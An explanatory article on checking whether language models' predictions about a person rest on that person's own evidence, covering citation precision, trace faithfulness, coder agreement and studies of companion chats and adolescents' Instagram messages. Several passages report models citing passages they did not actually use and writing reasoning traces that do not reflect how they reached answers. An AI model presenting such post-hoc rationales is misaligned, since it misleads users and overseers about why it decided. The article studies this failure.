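# Whether a language model's predictions about a person rest on that person's own evidence

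## Five questions to ask of a prediction about a person

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in reply to the text it receives. People increasingly use these models to make predictions about individuals. They give the model material about one person, such as chat messages, past film ratings or a short profile, and ask a question, such as whether the person will take a job or which box they would tick on a questionnaire. The model returns an answer, often a number. For example, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) had ten models predict 80 adolescents' questionnaire answers from their private Instagram messages in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*.

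Many current models write at some length before they answer. A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, before or alongside the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual order as the input, then the trace between special tags, then the final answer. When the subject is a person, the trace tends to read like a short case report in which the model quotes a message, interprets it, weighs it against another message and arrives at a figure.

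Training does not guarantee that a model's reasoning trace records how the model reached its figure, though readers will naturally take it that way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a well-known training method in which the model generates many traces, the developers keep those that end in the correct answer, and the model trains on those. This favours traces that help to reach correct answers, but it does not check that a trace is a valid derivation of the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that traces do have some influence on answers, though models rarely report it when asked.

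*User-specific evidence* is information about one person, from their conversation, history or profile, that is relevant to a prediction about them. If someone writes that they hate flying, that is user-specific evidence about how they will travel on their next holiday. The fact that most people in their country go on holiday by car is not user-specific evidence, although it may well be a better predictor.

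### How a forecast can be right without the person's evidence

A *base rate* is how common an outcome is in a population. A forecaster can make fairly accurate predictions from base rates alone, without knowing anything about the individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, built a predictor that answers each survey question with the average of the other participants' answers. Its error is the distance between the person's answer and that average, so it looks accurate wherever people mostly agree.

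Correlation can mislead in the same way. Nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others, so a predictor that has learned only this pattern will make predictions that correlate well with each person's real answers. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated respondents and found six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None reported how the simple average would have scored.

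A language model's default answers, the ones it gives when it has no personal information, also influence its predictions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) uses the word *prior* for these defaults together with the regularities in how people usually answer.

A stereotype works like a base rate for a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from social psychology, in which stereotyping means applying a group's prototype to an individual regardless of the evidence about that individual, with no implication of ill intent. The resulting forecast is right when the person is typical of the group. Models can rely on group membership much more than the facts warrant. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. *When Synthetic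 Users Fail* (2026) reports 60–69% for answers simulated by models.

A question may also be easy to guess without any evidence about the person. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer reading questions after most of a text has been removed. On one benchmark, where models accept or reject candidate answers, always replying "no" scores 55.6%. Open questions about a person's tastes are much harder to guess. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) reports a test of 1,000 questions such as "What multi-course dining style do I enjoy?" Without the conversation history, every model scored below 3%. A correct answer to such a question is fairly good evidence that the history mattered, but a correct yes or no about whether somebody will move house is much weaker evidence, because a guess would often be right too.

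### The five questions

Accuracy and a well-written trace therefore leave a good deal open. Five questions divide up what remains.

1. *Cited*: does the trace or the answer quote, paraphrase or point to a piece of the supplied evidence?
2. *Supported*: to what degree would the cited evidence, if true, justify the conclusion that the model draws from it?
3. *Used*: would the prediction have been different if someone had removed or changed the evidence?
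4. *Specific to this person*: how much of the history's effect depends on its being this person's history and not a similar person's?
5. *Improved by*: over many people, does supplying the evidence make predictions more accurate than those of a good predictor that lacks it?

Each question requires a different check. Comparing the trace with the input shows whether it cites a message. Whether the message supports the conclusion is a matter of judgment, and would be the same if a human had drawn the conclusion. Testing for use requires running the model again on an altered input, and testing for specificity requires substituting another person's history. Testing for improvement requires the real outcomes for many people. A single forecast cannot establish it, because an event with a forecast probability of 0.18 will sometimes happen.

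The answer can be yes to one question and no to the next. For example, a trace might quote a friend's comforting message as proof that somebody feels supported. The message is real and the quotation is accurate, so the trace cites evidence. But the evidence may not support the conclusion because, as Ding and colleagues point out, such a message shows that a friend offered support, not that the recipient felt it.

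Evidence can also support a conclusion without having produced it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied models that answer factual questions from retrieved passages and cite them. They call a citation *correct* if the passage entails the claim, and *faithful* if the passage also causally influenced the claim. To separate the two, they replaced a fact in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked again. A model that still gave the original date had learned it in training. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory in this way. The four largest of the six models cited passages for these claims about as often as for the rest. With the passages unaltered, a reader who followed such a citation would have found a passage that agreed with the claim, and no sign that the model hadn't used it.

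All six were open models of modest size, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest systems. But other work has found the same behaviour. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe *post-rationalization* as writing the answer first and then attaching a citation to whatever passage looks close enough. They found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Forecasts about people leave at least as much room for this. A model could arrive at a low probability from the base rate alone and then find one message among several thousand that fits.

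In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the models used the profiles they were given, but the profiles were not specific to one person. The researchers gave seven models the age, education, occupation and similar attributes of real survey respondents, and asked for each respondent's answers to 55 questions about values. The profiles changed the models' answers, and for five of the seven models the answers then correlated better with the respondents' own. The answers also moved towards the middle of the respondent's demographic group. In the model with the strongest shift, the predicted answers were closer to the group's centre than the real answers were for 83.2% of respondents. Substituting the real answers of another group member gives about 50%. The models would also have received exactly the same input for anyone else with the same listed attributes.

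Ahn and colleagues found that evidence about a specific person can inform a model's predictions without making them more accurate than the average answer. They subtracted the average answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions to isolate individual differences. GPT-4.1's predictions, based on a detailed description of each participant, accounted for only 4.44% of the variation in those differences. When the researchers reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, the figure fell to at most 0.036%, which shows that the predictions reflected something specific to each person. But predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than the language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point scales.

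The word "good" in the definition of improvement matters. In *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, Gupta (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, predict shoppers' ratings of coats on a five-point scale. The model's average error was 1.694 without the shopper's history and 1.074 with it, but guessing 3 for every coat gives an average error of 1.236. About three quarters of the apparent gain therefore only made up for how badly the model guessed without the history.

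Nor does improvement imply the questions that come before it in the list. Gupta gives a small worked example. Suppose a person's rating of an item is

*y* = 3 + *a* + *bx*,

where *a* is +1 for a generous rater and −1 for a harsh one, *x* is +1 or −1 according to some feature of the item, and *b* is +½ or −½ according to whether the person likes that feature. A forecaster with no history predicts 3 and is off by 1 on average. A forecaster who learns only the person's average rating predicts 3 + *a* and is off by ½. The history has halved the error, yet every item gets the same prediction, and the forecaster has learned nothing about which items the person prefers. The history of any other equally generous or equally harsh rater would have done just as well. Whether an effect counts as specific therefore depends on what "similar" means in the comparison, and anyone who reports such a test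 has to say how they chose the similar person.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The concern that an explanation can convince people without being true of the model predates reasoning traces. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Much later work relies on this distinction. The paper discusses tools that highlight the important words in an input or generate a justification afterwards, but the distinction applies to reasoning traces with little adjustment.

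Jacovi and Goldberg's most practical conclusion is that human judgments of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether the explanation was faithful, they would not have needed the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

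They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates and so loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and kinds of input.

Checking that a trace cites real messages, and that those messages support its forecast about a person, shows only that the trace is plausible. *Trace faithfulness* is agreement between what the trace presents as driving the answer and what actually drove it. A trace can be unfaithful by citing a message that made no difference to the answer, or by leaving out one that did.

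A trace can also be right or wrong about the person's own reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates predicting a decision, producing a rationale for it and explaining it. A model can predict choices from regularities in the population and then attach fluent psychological rationales to them. Trace faithfulness concerns only the model's own computation, so a perfectly faithful trace could still be wrong about why the person chose as they did.

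### What hangs on the answers

Confusing these questions can cause harm in mental health care. A model might infer from friends' kind messages that a teenager feels supported. If the teenager actually feels alone, but a clinician finds the quoted messages persuasive, the teenager may go without help.

The same question arises in everyday use of personal assistants. Hornstein's article *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* notes that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on their preferences. People who allow this give up some privacy in exchange for help that fits them, but they don't get that help if the notes only push the assistant towards a stereotype.

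It also matters whether people can contest judgments about themselves. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found their credit standing insufficient. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a person must be able to understand which of their data the automated process used, and how. It suggested that an explanation might state how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is nearly the definition of *used* above.

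A list of sources doesn't show whether a prediction depends on them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) presents a tool that shows people the inferences a model draws from their chat history and links each underlying observation to the message it came from. The link lets someone object that a message was a joke, but it doesn't show whether the model would draw the same inference without that message.

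### An invented example

Maya and all the numbers about her are invented. She has a job offer in another city. A model receives her message history and forecasts the probability that she will accept. Its trace cites a message in which she writes that she won't leave her mother, but does not mention a message about rent. Someone then reruns the model on altered inputs, including one that replaces Maya's history with a similar person's. At the time of the forecasts, nobody knows what she will decide.

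| What the model receives | Forecast probability that Maya takes the job |
|---|---|
| The question, without her history | 0.30 |
| The question and her full history | 0.18 |
| Her history without the message about her mother | 0.19 |
| Her history without the message about rent | 0.29 |
| A similar person's history in place of hers | 0.20 |

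## Checking what evidence a reasoning trace cites

A reader needs only the trace and the person's messages to check what the trace cites. The work is mostly clerical, but mistakes are possible at every step.

### From the trace to the messages

The first step is to split the trace into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. "Maya is close to her mother and dislikes big cities" contains two claims, and a message about her mother can support only the first. Models can do this splitting. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models infer what a user wants from earlier chats, used GPT-4o to break each preference into separate checklist items, with an average of 2.9 items per preference.

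Some claims appeal to evidence without identifying any, such as "Her messages suggest that she is cautious." A checker should count such a claim as uncited, because searching for a message that might fit would mean supplying the citation for the model. Ordinary chatbot answers often make this kind of appeal. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 answers and found that 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.33% included a web address.

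For the other claims, the checker looks for the message that the trace cites. A text search will find an exact quotation, but finding a paraphrased one takes some reading. The checker then verifies three plain facts about any candidate message.

One thing to check is who wrote the cited text. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the dataset in *RealCompanion* from ten people's long-running chats with an AI companion, which wrote more than half of the messages. Many of the companion's messages also included suggested replies that the user could tap to send. There were 32,688 of these, and users almost never sent them. A careless program would attribute these suggestions to one of the speakers. The researchers had to correct the speaker on 290 claims about the ten people. When they later asked AI systems to describe the same people, they let a claim rest on the companion's words only if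 the person had affirmed, repeated or built on them.

The dates of cited messages also matter. A message cannot be evidence for a prediction if the person sent it afterwards, and Behnam and colleagues withdrew four test items for an error of this kind. A genuine message can also be out of date. In a third of the histories in Kim and colleagues' test, the user once held the opposite preference in the same situation.

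Another thing to check is direction, meaning whether the person who wrote the message affirms something, denies it or only hopes for it. Someone who writes "I'd love to live by the sea" has not said that they live there. Behnam and colleagues list aspirations recorded as facts among the typical errors in the claims their checks rejected.

The checker reads the message in context only after this step, and then decides whether it contains what the trace attributes to it. Judging whether an accurately reported message also justifies the forecast is a separate task, and researchers have developed a sentence-level codebook for it.

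Checking that every pointer leads to a real message isn't enough, because the message may not support the claim that cites it. All 18,983 pointers in Behnam and colleagues' dataset lead to real messages, but the researchers warn that this establishes only that the messages exist. Their audit judged 3,378 profile claims and found 1,471 supported as they stood and 455 unsupported. Most of the rest needed repair or another look.

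### Precision and recall

Two fractions summarise the result:

*citation precision* = citations that pass every check ÷ all citations in the trace

*citation recall* = relevant messages that the trace cites correctly ÷ all relevant messages in the history

Suppose that Maya's trace makes four citations, again invented.

| Claim in the trace | What the history contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maya won't leave her mother | Maya wrote that she won't leave her mother | Passes |
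| Maya likes the people she works with | Maya wrote "my team are lovely" | Passes, as a paraphrase |
| Maya finds the new city unfriendly | A friend wrote this and Maya didn't reply | Wrong speaker |
| Maya has decided to stay | Maya wrote that she hasn't decided to stay | Wrong direction |

Two of the four citations pass, so precision is 2/4 = 0.5. To measure recall, someone has to read the history and list the relevant messages. Suppose two readers agree on five: the ones about her mother, her team and the rent, the one in which she is undecided, and one about her partner's work. The trace reports two of these correctly, so recall is 2/5 = 0.4. If a checker also counted relevant messages that the trace cites but misreports, recall would be 3/5, because the trace cites the undecided message but reverses its meaning.

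It is easy to inflate either precision or recall alone. A trace that cited only the message about Maya's mother would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. For the trace in the table, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.44.

### Four ways to match a claim to a message

*Exact matching* takes little computation and gives a clear result, but it rejects good citations whose wording has changed. In a 2024 competition to extract phrases from Reddit posts, some models corrected the writers' typing errors, so their quotations no longer matched. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that most teams added a step to align the extracted phrases with the original text. Human annotators also change the wording. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026)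 describes repairing 28 annotations in a set of about 1,600 posts because the annotated phrase paraphrased the post or didn't match it. Exact matching also accepts a word-for-word quotation from the wrong person.

*Entailment models* take two texts and estimate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They can handle paraphrase, but they can mislead when researchers use them only to check for contradiction. Chim and colleagues scored the teams' written summaries by the absence of contradiction with an expert's summary, averaged over every pair of sentences. An unrelated sentence does well on this score because it contradicts nothing. A year later, Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues (2025) used the same score in *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*. One team's extracted evidence had almost nothing in common with the experts' (a recall of −0.03 on a scale where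 unrelated text scores near zero), yet its summaries of people's timelines scored 0.86 for consistency. For checking citations, the useful test is whether the cited message entails the claim.

A *model judge* is a language model with instructions to grade the match. It can use context that an entailment model isn't given, but its grades depend on how the instructions are worded. Behnam and colleagues had a model audit their dataset, and it found 952 items with major problems. After they corrected two faults in the instructions, a second audit found 633. Judges can also be consistently harsh or lenient. In the same project, the judge that graded replies disagreed with a human reader on 113 of 500 replies and gave the lower grade on 81 of those 113.

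*Human coding* remains the standard for the other three, but it is slow. Coders also leave some evidence unmarked. In the 2025 competition, annotators marked only the most salient phrase for each element of a person's state, so a system that found another valid phrase would have lost precision. Tseriotou and colleagues ranked the teams on recall partly for this reason and partly because they considered missing evidence worse than including extra evidence.

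### Agreement between coders

If two careful people cannot agree on whether a message contains what a trace attributes to it, a precision of 0.5 measures one person's habits. The share of cases on which coders agree is a poor guide, because they will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two coders judge 100 citations and each passes 90. By chance they would both pass a citation 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. If they actually agree on 86 citations, their agreement is only 4 percentage points above chance, and κ = 0.04 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.22.

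Two results from Behnam and colleagues show how much kappa's correction for chance agreement depends on the task. Their judge and the human reader agreed on whether a reply brought up the past for 90.6% of replies, for a kappa of 0.804. Two models that sorted questions into sixteen categories agreed less often, on 88.0%, but had a higher kappa of 0.866 because chance agreement is much less likely with sixteen categories. The overall figure also hides weaker agreement on some questions, with kappa falling to 0.403 on those that one model called a basic fact and the other a routine.

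Not every study can report agreement between coders. Biswas and Lin had one person check their classifier's labels for whether users questioned an answer, and that person agreed with 89% to 92% of the positive labels. They point out that a second person might have judged the labels differently. Even a high kappa doesn't show that labels are correct, since two coders with the same blind spot will agree very well.

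### RealCompanion

Behnam and colleagues applied this procedure on a large scale. The ten relationships lasted 36 to 120 days and produced 27,218 messages, 73% of them from just two relationships. A model rewrote all the messages to protect the participants. From each conversation, the researchers derived a profile of what the person had said, a persona describing how the person thinks, feels and decides, and two sets of test items. The labels come with references to the messages they are based on, as do 3,579 of the 3,580 individual claims in the profiles.

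Five stages produced the labels for replies to a person's message:

- **Stage A.** A model works out what the message refers to and where a record of it would be: in the current thread, in the profile, in an earlier exchange, in the companion's own past behaviour, or nowhere.
- **Stage B.** The pipeline retrieves candidate records and checks each against the conversation. It can remove a link but never add one.
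- **Stage C.** Nineteen fixed rules classify the item by the kind of context that survived.
- **Stage D.** A model writes a reference reply from that context alone and lists the messages behind it.
- **Stage E.** A model checks that the evidence supports the reply and that the category fits. Items that fail go back for repair or drop out.

In one case, a user wrote that somebody called Julian was "my exact standard". Stage A placed Julian in the profile, and stage B found eight matching claims. Four had no evidence from before the message, and two more failed a comparison with the messages. The remaining two were about the user's crush on Julian and about his smile and hugs. It was typical for half the claims to fail this comparison. In its final pass, stage B matched 1,544 profile claims and kept 752, so 51% of the links that looked plausible failed.

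The dataset also gives a rare estimate of how often a person's past is needed. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, only 40, or 3.4%, required anything outside the current thread. Excluding those where the last ten messages already contained the necessary fact leaves 1.3%. When the past was needed, the most distant necessary message was a median of 2,157 messages back. For most messages to a companion, then, a reasoning trace should cite nothing from the distant past. A forecast about a job offer probably draws on more of a person's history than a chat reply does, so the 3.4% shouldn't be applied to Maya.

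Models often cite a person's earlier messages when they are available, even if the reply doesn't need them. In a test on 120 messages that required no earlier context, replies never brought up the past when the model saw the message alone. When the model also saw ten earlier messages picked by a keyword search, 50.8% of replies brought up the past. Labelling those same ten messages "retrieved memories" raised the share to 60.8%, so whether a model cites evidence may depend partly on how the evidence is labelled.

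Language models did most of the labelling. A different model audited the result, and people checked samples of its findings against the conversations. In the final check, 7 of the 1,533 reference replies (0.46%) failed. The auditor faulted stage A's explanation of where the record would be on 25.8% of items, most often because something listed as absent was in the last ten messages. Human readers upheld 34 of the 40 complaints they examined, so about a fifth of the explanations were wrong. Judging the labels by these explanations would have made the labels look much worse than they were, and the same approach could just as easily make bad labels look good.

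In the last part of the project, three AI agent systems read each person's entire history and wrote the persona from scratch. The abstract reports an F1 of 0.71 for all three, with the conclusion that they see the person "and then imagine more". In the detailed results, F1 is slightly lower, at 0.69 to 0.70, with recall of 0.86 to 0.89 and precision of only 0.56 to 0.59. For every hundred entries a system recovered, it added about seventy to eighty that were not in the reference persona.

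"Imagine" is too strong a word for much of this surplus. The pipeline that wrote the reference personas cut off its input after a fixed number of characters, so the longest histories got some of the least detailed personas. For the four longest, the pipeline had found evidence for 83% to 94% of the personality dimensions that the systems added, but then dropped them. The low precision is therefore partly due to an incomplete answer key. Any precision figure can have this problem, because a correct citation counts as wrong if the answer key omits it.

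### Finding the right earlier conversation

An accurate quotation doesn't help much if it comes from the wrong occasion. Kim and colleagues designed their 756 simulated histories around this problem. Each history has eight earlier sessions and a new request, and what the user wants depends on the situation. One researcher wants classical proofs when writing for Dr. Chen, who objects to computational methods, and computational proofs when writing with Dr. Park, who encourages them. A model that gets a new request involving Dr. Chen has to rely on the earlier Chen sessions and ignore the Park ones.

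None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. Kim and colleagues read this as a failure to discern which earlier context matters, but the scores measure that ability only indirectly. GPT-4o compared each preference the model wrote down with the true one, giving half marks for a partial match. A model could lose marks by picking the wrong session, or by picking the right one and misreading the user's feedback in it. GPT-4o's agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.769 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure. The tested models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the best, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current systems would score.

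### Evidence for a verdict already given

Chim, Tseriotou and their colleagues scored entries in competitions run by CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. In 2024 the organisers gave each team the posts that 125 people had written on a Reddit forum about suicide, and the risk level that experts had assigned to each person. The systems had to extract phrases from each person's posts that supported the assigned level. Two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the reference phrases, and on the 13 posts that both marked, their agreement was 0.96 on a relaxed form of F1.

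Recall here was the similarity between each reference phrase and the closest phrase the system extracted, averaged over all reference phrases. The best team scored 0.944. But a system can raise this score by extracting more text, so Chim and colleagues also reported a version that is reduced in proportion when a system extracts more words than the annotators did. Two teams with the same recall of 0.910 scored 0.742 and 0.197 on this version.

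The 2025 task asked for evidence of both helpful and harmful states of mind. The best overall recall was 0.64, but the measure was rescaled, so this score is not directly comparable with the previous year's. Nearly every team found harmful evidence more easily, with best scores of 0.71 for harmful and 0.59 for helpful evidence. Tseriotou and colleagues suggest that positive experiences leave subtler signs in text. A checker who looked only at precision would miss this gap, and a case file that leaves out what keeps a person going can mislead even if every quotation in it is accurate. By 2026 the series had moved on to what Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026) call structured modelling of self-states. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that identified the dominant state in each post, predicted moments of change and summarised how a person's mood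 developed.

The 2024 task was designed to put the judgment before the evidence. Hu and colleagues used the same order in a system that makes its own risk judgments. It assigns a post one of four risk levels and extracts supporting phrases, but deletes the phrases if it assigns the lowest level. The extracted evidence scores an F1 of 0.76 against the annotators' phrases. In testing, the system wrongly assigned the lowest level to 37 posts, and the rule deletes any evidence the system finds in such posts.

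Chim and colleagues do not claim that the phrases extracted in the 2024 task explain anyone's risk. A citation count records only what the model mentioned, and models do cite passages they have not used. Maya's trace would have the same precision (0.5) and recall (0.4) if the model had arrived at 0.18 before reading any messages.

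## Whether the cited evidence supports the conclusion

A model can quote a real message, attribute it to the right person and still draw a conclusion that the message doesn't justify. Maya wrote that she won't leave her mother, but if her mother is also moving to the new city, that message is no reason to expect Maya to turn down the job there.

### Relevance and sufficiency

Evidence is *relevant* to a claim if it bears on the claim, and *sufficient* if it is enough to establish it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from legal scholarship, where relevance is a property of a single item and sufficiency is a property of all the evidence together. In an example from a test of assistants that answer questions from records of past conversations, someone asks how many days a remote shutter release for a camera took to arrive. One record shows that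 it was ordered on February 5, and another that it arrived on February 10. Each record is relevant, but the assistant needs both to work out the answer, five days. A search that ranked records by similarity to the question returned the order and several other records about photography but missed the arrival, and the assistant replied with something about selling an old tripod.

Evidence can justify changing a forecast without proving the outcome, but the size of the change should match the strength of the evidence. Suppose 0.30, the forecast without Maya's history, is a sensible starting point. The odds that she accepts the job are then 0.43 (0.30 to 0.70). At a forecast of 0.18, the odds are 0.22, about half as high. By Bayes' rule, her messages justify that change only if they are about twice as likely to come from someone who will turn the job down as from someone who will accept it. A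 message about a close bond with a mother could easily fail this test, because plenty of people who move away also write such messages.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) defines sufficiency differently, as a particular model's chance of answering correctly when it has the evidence. It estimates this chance by having the model answer repeatedly and counting the correct answers. The same evidence can be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another, depending on each model's existing knowledge. This definition is practical for deciding whether a model should answer or keep searching. For predictions about people, though, evidence can meet the definition even when the model is relying only on a base rate. An empty history would count as almost sufficient for any question that nine people in ten answer the same way.

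In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give the right answer without evidence that is sufficient in the legal sense. They used transcripts of interviews about depression, with scores for symptoms such as poor sleep. For each of 343 participants, they checked whether the transcript contained enough evidence to settle whether the person had each of eight symptoms. A statement counted only if it was about the participant, the right period and the symptom in question, and was not later withdrawn. For example, "My mother can't sleep at all" doesn't count because it is about someone else.

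Only 17.1% of the 2,744 cases had sufficient evidence. Xu and colleagues then tested three lightweight models on 87 of the cases, with four kinds of prompt. Depending on the model and prompt, 69.2% to 96.9% of the correct answers lacked sufficient support. One prompt required a decisive quotation from the patient before the answer, but this made little difference. Under that prompt, 47% to 54% of all predictions were correct but unsupported, compared with 48% to 49% under the simplest prompt.

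The study judged whether evidence was sufficient by combining the votes of three language models. When the researchers altered the evidence in a controlled way, individual models recognised the intended result only 4% to 28% of the time, while people did so 80% to 92% of the time. But two people also labelled 120 of the cases independently and blind, with a third settling disagreements. By their labels, an average of 79.1% of correct answers were unsupported, compared with 81.8% by the models' votes. The human check therefore supports the main result, though on a small sample. The 17.1% figure doesn't generalise to other interviews, because it averages 74.1% in a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews with 1.9% in a much larger English set.

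### The Instagram study

Ding and colleagues looked for the same gap in private conversations and studied the traces as well as the answers. Their 80 participants, aged 12 to 18, came from a larger study of depression and suicide risk in American pediatric practices. The participants' Instagram archives held about 2.41 million messages, of which they wrote 31.6% and the people they were talking to wrote the rest. The models saw only messages from the 30 days before each participant filled in the questionnaires, because the questionnaires asked about the past month.

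The eight questionnaires had 45 scored questions in all, covering negative experiences with peers, communication about mental health, support from friends, discrimination, problematic social media use, sleep, comparison with others, and belonging. The ten models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the researchers could keep the messages on secure machines. The models had between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters and were smaller than the leading commercial systems.

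The researchers compared four ways of organising the evidence:

- **Raw messages.** The model reads the month's messages in batches.
- **Structured notes.** The model takes the 25 highest-ranked conversations, writes notes with quotations, counts and dates, and merges them into one summary of the person.
- **Search by question.** A search engine retrieves passages that resemble the wording of the questionnaire.
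- **Search by probe.** The search uses phrases closer to how people write, such as a template for somebody who went to bed but was still awake at a certain time.

Each model made every prediction five times, and the study scored the median of the valid answers. The prompt allowed a model to return no answer if the evidence was insufficient, but the study treated such responses as invalid runs. If a model gave no answer in three of the five runs, its score came from the other two. The study therefore couldn't credit a model for withholding a prediction when the messages contained too little evidence.

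Searching by probe, which was designed to find messages on the topic, produced more exact matches to individual answers than searching by question on all eight questionnaires, by an average of 3.2 percentage points. But it made predictions of overall scores on the support questionnaire less accurate, by 3.3 points on the study's measure of closeness.

### Coding the traces

For the trace analysis, Ding and colleagues used predictions of overall scores from the search by probe. They ranked these by error and selected 102 traces with lower error and 102 with higher error, covering all ten models and all eight questionnaires. A locally run model then replaced each quotation or paraphrase of a private message with a short description, such as "self-harm message". The researchers merged these descriptions into 33 evidence types.

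They coded the traces sentence by sentence. Each sentence received one primary code for its main function, and a secondary code if it clearly did something else as well. The most important codes separate finding evidence from interpreting it and from judging whether it supports an answer. A trace about sleep might contain all of these:

| What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|
| Finds evidence | Reports that the participant sent messages after midnight |
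| Interprets evidence and infers behavior | Concludes that late-night messaging is common for this participant |
| Interprets evidence and infers a feeling | Concludes that the participant is distressed about sleep |
| Judges evidence | Decides whether the late messages count towards a question about sleep |

Other codes mark sentences that assign a score, express doubt or go back to check an earlier step. Two annotators independently coded 40 traces containing 6,658 sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.865 for primary codes and 0.753 for secondary codes, both high for such fine distinctions.

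For the other 164 traces, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the codes and a person checked every one. Kappa between the proposals and the final codes was 0.91, which Ding and colleagues describe only as concordance within the workflow. This is weak evidence that the codes are right, because the checker saw each proposal before deciding and may have anchored on it. A checker who accepted every proposal would have produced perfect agreement. The figure is higher than the agreement between two people working independently, which could be explained by anchoring or by a very good model. Someone would have to code a sample of these traces without seeing the proposals to tell which explanation is right.

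To protect the participants, no researcher read the messages. The coders could therefore judge only whether the evidence, as the trace described it, would support the conclusion. They could not tell if a message described as supportive was sarcastic, or if a friend had written it about somebody else. The researchers also did not run an ablation, removing the cited messages to see whether the scores changed, so the codes describe the content of the traces but do not show what caused the predictions.

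### Where the messages were enough

The 204 traces contain 11,590 mentions of evidence. Everyday chitchat makes up 15.0% of them, expressions of affection 11.5%, and offers of emotional support 9.4%. The mix depends heavily on the questionnaire. Sleep difficulty accounts for 53.3% of the evidence on sleep, affection for 45.7% of the evidence on belonging, and offers of support for 32.1% of the evidence on support.

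The models did best on discrimination, negative peer experiences and communication about mental health. Much of what these questionnaires cover can happen in the messages themselves, such as blaming someone for their weight or talking about suicidal thoughts. In the discrimination traces, insults about appearance, remarks about race or sexual orientation, and racial slurs made up 85.3% of the evidence.

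The model had to find such messages and also identify whom they concerned. In one accurate trace on discrimination, it counted remarks about the participant's race and weight but excluded a remark about sexuality because it was aimed at another person. In an accurate trace on peer experiences, it matched a blocking incident and an embarrassing public post to the corresponding questions and excluded an insult directed at someone else.

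### Four recurring faults

Some of the less accurate traces treated any remark about race or sexuality as discrimination against the participant. Another trace took a conversation about someone else being blocked as indirect evidence that the participant had been blocked. Xu and colleagues' rule that a statement must concern the participant would exclude this evidence, even if it is relevant to the topic.

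A message can involve the right people but have the wrong direction, for example when the participant comforts a friend and the question is about receiving comfort. One model found several references to suicidal thoughts, along with messages in which the participant responded to friends' disclosures. It pooled them all and predicted 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4 for a participant who had reported 0. Models could also be too strict about direction. One model retrieved several supportive exchanges but dismissed many of them because the participant was giving the support, the friend was asking for it, or the conversation seemed casual. It predicted a support score of 0 for a participant who had reported 3.2.

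Models sometimes treated behavior as if it showed how a participant felt. In another trace on support, the model found messages in which friends replied kindly, listened and offered practical help. It took these as direct evidence, inferred that the answer would therefore be high, and predicted 3.8 for a participant who had reported 0. On the belonging questionnaire, a model inferred closeness from affectionate language and frequent two-way conversation, and predicted the maximum score of 7 for a participant who had reported 2.

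Ding and colleagues interpret both cases as models mistaking visible interaction for inner experience. This fits the belonging case well, because that questionnaire asks participants whether they felt they belonged. It fits the support case less well, because that questionnaire asks how often certain events happened, and messages can show those events. A typical item is "A friend/follower posted or messaged me to help me through a problem". The models also did well on the discrimination questionnaire, which asks whether participants "felt discriminated against". Whether a questionnaire asks about events or feelings therefore doesn't fully explain where the models succeeded and failed.

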